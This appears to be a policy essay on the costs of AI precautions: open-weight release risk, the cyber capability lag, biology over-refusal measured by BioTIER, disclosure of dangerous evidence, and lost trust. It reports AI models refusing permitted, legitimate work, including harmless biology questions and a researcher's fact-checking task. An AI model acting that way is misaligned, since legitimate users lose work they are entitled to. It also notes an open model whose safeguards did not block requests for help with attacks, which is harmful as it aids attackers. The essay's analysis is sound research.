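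A mistaken release does more harm when the weights are open. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100 a month. If the developer of a closed model notices the danger and withdraws the model after three months, the loss is 300. If the weights are open and the danger lasts three years, the loss is 3,600. If holding the model back causes a loss of 1, doing so is justified when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 300 for the closed model, or 1 in 3,600 for the open one. Anterola and colleagues account for this difference by using a larger multiplier for open weights than for public access through a company's own service, though their values are assumptions.

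AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the benefits of open models. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and rely on it not to change, and some safety research requires access to the weights. People go without these benefits while a developer holds a model back, but the developer can still release it later.

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In July 2026, it estimated this lag at four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. On single cyber tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because AISI has fewer networks to test on than single tasks.

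Suppose a hospital needs a year to replace its most vulnerable equipment. If it starts when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, and open models match that ability four to seven months later, the hospital will finish five to eight months after they do. If it waits for a documented attack, it will finish even later.

The lag may change. AISI warns that its estimate, which covers only cyber skills, doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Later in July, a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found that the open model Kimi K3 was significantly below the latest closed models. Kimi K3 was still the best open model yet at cyber tasks, according to The Decoder, and its safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks.

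The lower price of open models could shorten the useful part of the lag. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either of two closed models, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable on these networks, but an attacker could buy about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with a closed model.

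### Harmless questions that models refuse

False alarms have become easier to measure. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 542 biology questions written by 15 specialists. A model should refuse to answer 398 of them for the general public, but it should answer 149 of those for verified researchers. The other 144 are harmless, though some touch on risky subjects, and a model should answer them. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio reports results from repeating the test on models already in use.

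| Model | Date in 2026 | Risky questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 November | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early November | About 80% | 97–99% |

In October, Opus 5.5 refused nearly two-thirds of the harmless questions. A week later it answered many more of them and still refused almost all the risky ones, so at least some of the earlier refusals provided little protection. Grok 4.7 rarely refused a harmless question but answered about one risky question in five by November.

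How much these errors matter depends on how rare dangerous users are. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone who would use the answer to cause harm, and the November rates apply. Opus 5.5 would block about 43,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one. Grok 4.7 would block between 1,000 and 3,000 but miss a fifth of the dangerous ones. Everyday questions are usually further from risky subjects than the test questions, so both would probably raise fewer false alarms in practice.

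In September, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to explain a laboratory method used to detect infections in patients' samples. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, scored Opus 5's answer at 75% and the best open-model answers at 85%, including one that cost five cents.

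This was one question, marked by the person who wrote it, so it is weak evidence about which models are better. But it illustrates how a refusal can send a legitimate user to a model that nobody monitors. A malicious user could have switched models too, so refusing to answer would have given little protection even if the question had been dangerous. Refusals protect more when the closed model can do something that open ones can't.

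Turner ran into the same problem while checking his review of AI biosecurity research. He gave a group of AI agents his manuscript and sources and asked them to verify every claim and statistic. The work went well until nearly every model he tried began refusing because of the subject. He finished the checking by hand and warned readers that he might have missed mistakes. The filters had made it harder to check research meant to help prevent misuse.

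Developers can reduce these costs by giving verified researchers more access. Anthropic has started such a programme for life scientists, and Marshall and colleagues designed their categories with this kind of access in mind. But a dangerous user may be a qualified scientist. Denmark's biosecurity centre found that AI helps competent people most, and they are also the most likely to pass a credential check.

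### Slower defence and lost trust

Restrictions can also use up the time defenders have to prepare. Dozens of security leaders warned that the US government's June order could weaken American cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said it set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". These were predictions made within days of the order. Still, the models were unavailable for 19 days, about a tenth to a sixth of a four-to-seven-month lag.

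False alarms can make people less willing to act on later warnings. *The boy who cried wolf*, by Roulston and Smith, adds this effect to the cost-loss rule through a compliance rate, q, which is the chance that people act on a warning. The expected cost after a warning is then q × C + (1 − q) × p × L.

Suppose the cost of acting is still 1, the loss is still 1,000, and 90% of people act on a warning of a 10% chance of harm. The expected cost is 0.9 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9. If earlier false alarms have reduced compliance to 60%, the expected cost rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 100, or 40.6. A warning of a 1 in 500 chance is worth giving under the basic rule, but at 60% compliance it saves only 0.6. It would take about 50 such warnings to offset the 29.7 that reduced compliance adds to the expected cost for a single 10% warning. Public warnings may therefore need a higher threshold than precautions a developer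 can take alone.

False alarms are unavoidable even when the estimates are perfect. People who correctly act on a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm will see no harm about 999 times out of 1,000. They may be more patient with false alarms if the warning includes the probability and the reason the precaution is still worthwhile.

Hidden restrictions can damage a company's credibility too, even out of proportion to the traffic they affect. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on its help with some AI research, whereas users got a notice when it diverted a biology or cybersecurity question. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, said they strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype.

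### Evidence that outsiders can't check

A complete pathway would be the most convincing evidence of danger, but publishing it could help attackers. Responsible researchers may therefore withhold the evidence sceptics most want, which makes the lack of a published pathway less reassuring. Suppose there is a 20% chance that researchers have found a pathway, and a 10% chance that they would publish it if they had. Seeing nothing published lowers the chance that they have found one only to about 18%.

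The same secrecy can keep a weak claim from being checked. In September, Anthropic reported that over 30 days it had identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning biological activity. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) explains that the people in the company's case studies were working scientists, and that Anthropic couldn't be certain whether they intended harm. The company did not name their institutions or countries. Naming them could have ruined innocent people's careers, but without names outsiders can't investigate whether Anthropic stopped a danger or interrupted legitimate research.

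Willison (2026) quotes the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who complained that the bioweapon warning "leaves so much to the imagination that we insert with fear". Withholding details may be the right decision, but it can still have this effect.

Experts also disputed the evidence behind the June order. CyberScoop reported that some argued the research hadn't shown anyone bypassing Fable 5's safeguards to reach the dangerous new abilities that worried officials. One outside expert, Katie Moussouris, could examine the research because Anthropic gave her a copy. This allowed some scrutiny, but Anthropic had an interest in the outcome and had chosen the reviewer.

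Cryptographers could check the attack on HAWK more easily, because anyone could test it on a small version that protected nothing. Biologists can substitute harmless organisms, but success with a harmless organism doesn't prove that every step would work with a dangerous one. Anterola and colleagues note that companies' capability tests are also often private.

### Sharing evidence with fewer people

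One remedy comes from computer security, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. Sørensen describes a Microsoft-led team that found a weakness in the software used to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The team withheld the finding until it had given fixes to the screening providers. This approach works well when a few organisations can fix the problem, but it helps less when the danger comes from a general ability that no single fix removes.

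Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop supported tiered disclosure, in which the public might learn the broad structure of a risk model and its main conclusions, while trusted technical bodies would also see the detailed scenarios and numbers. Outsiders could question whether an assessor had left out an important kind of attack, but they couldn't check whether the evidence for a particular step was sound. Each additional person with access to the details could also leak them.

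Companies may not want to report a danger they haven't yet fixed, even to trusted bodies, because the report could expose them to lawsuits. The participants suggested legal protection, or safe harbour, for people who disclose such dangers in good faith. They also pointed to NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems, which addressed companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. Legal protection has to be narrow, though, or a company could use disclosure to escape responsibility for a danger it should have fixed.

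Independent reviewers could examine the full evidence and publish a judgement without revealing the attack pathway. Jackson and colleagues argue that an organisation shouldn't sell services to a developer and later audit it, and they suggest assigning reviewers at random to reduce conflicts of interest. The pool of reviewers may be small, since few experts understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity.

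Reviewers who are independent of companies can still face pressure from governments. The workshop considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines results from many separate models. That panel needs consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer lower estimates of risk. A small group of specialists could decide faster, but it might struggle to win public trust or get companies' evidence.
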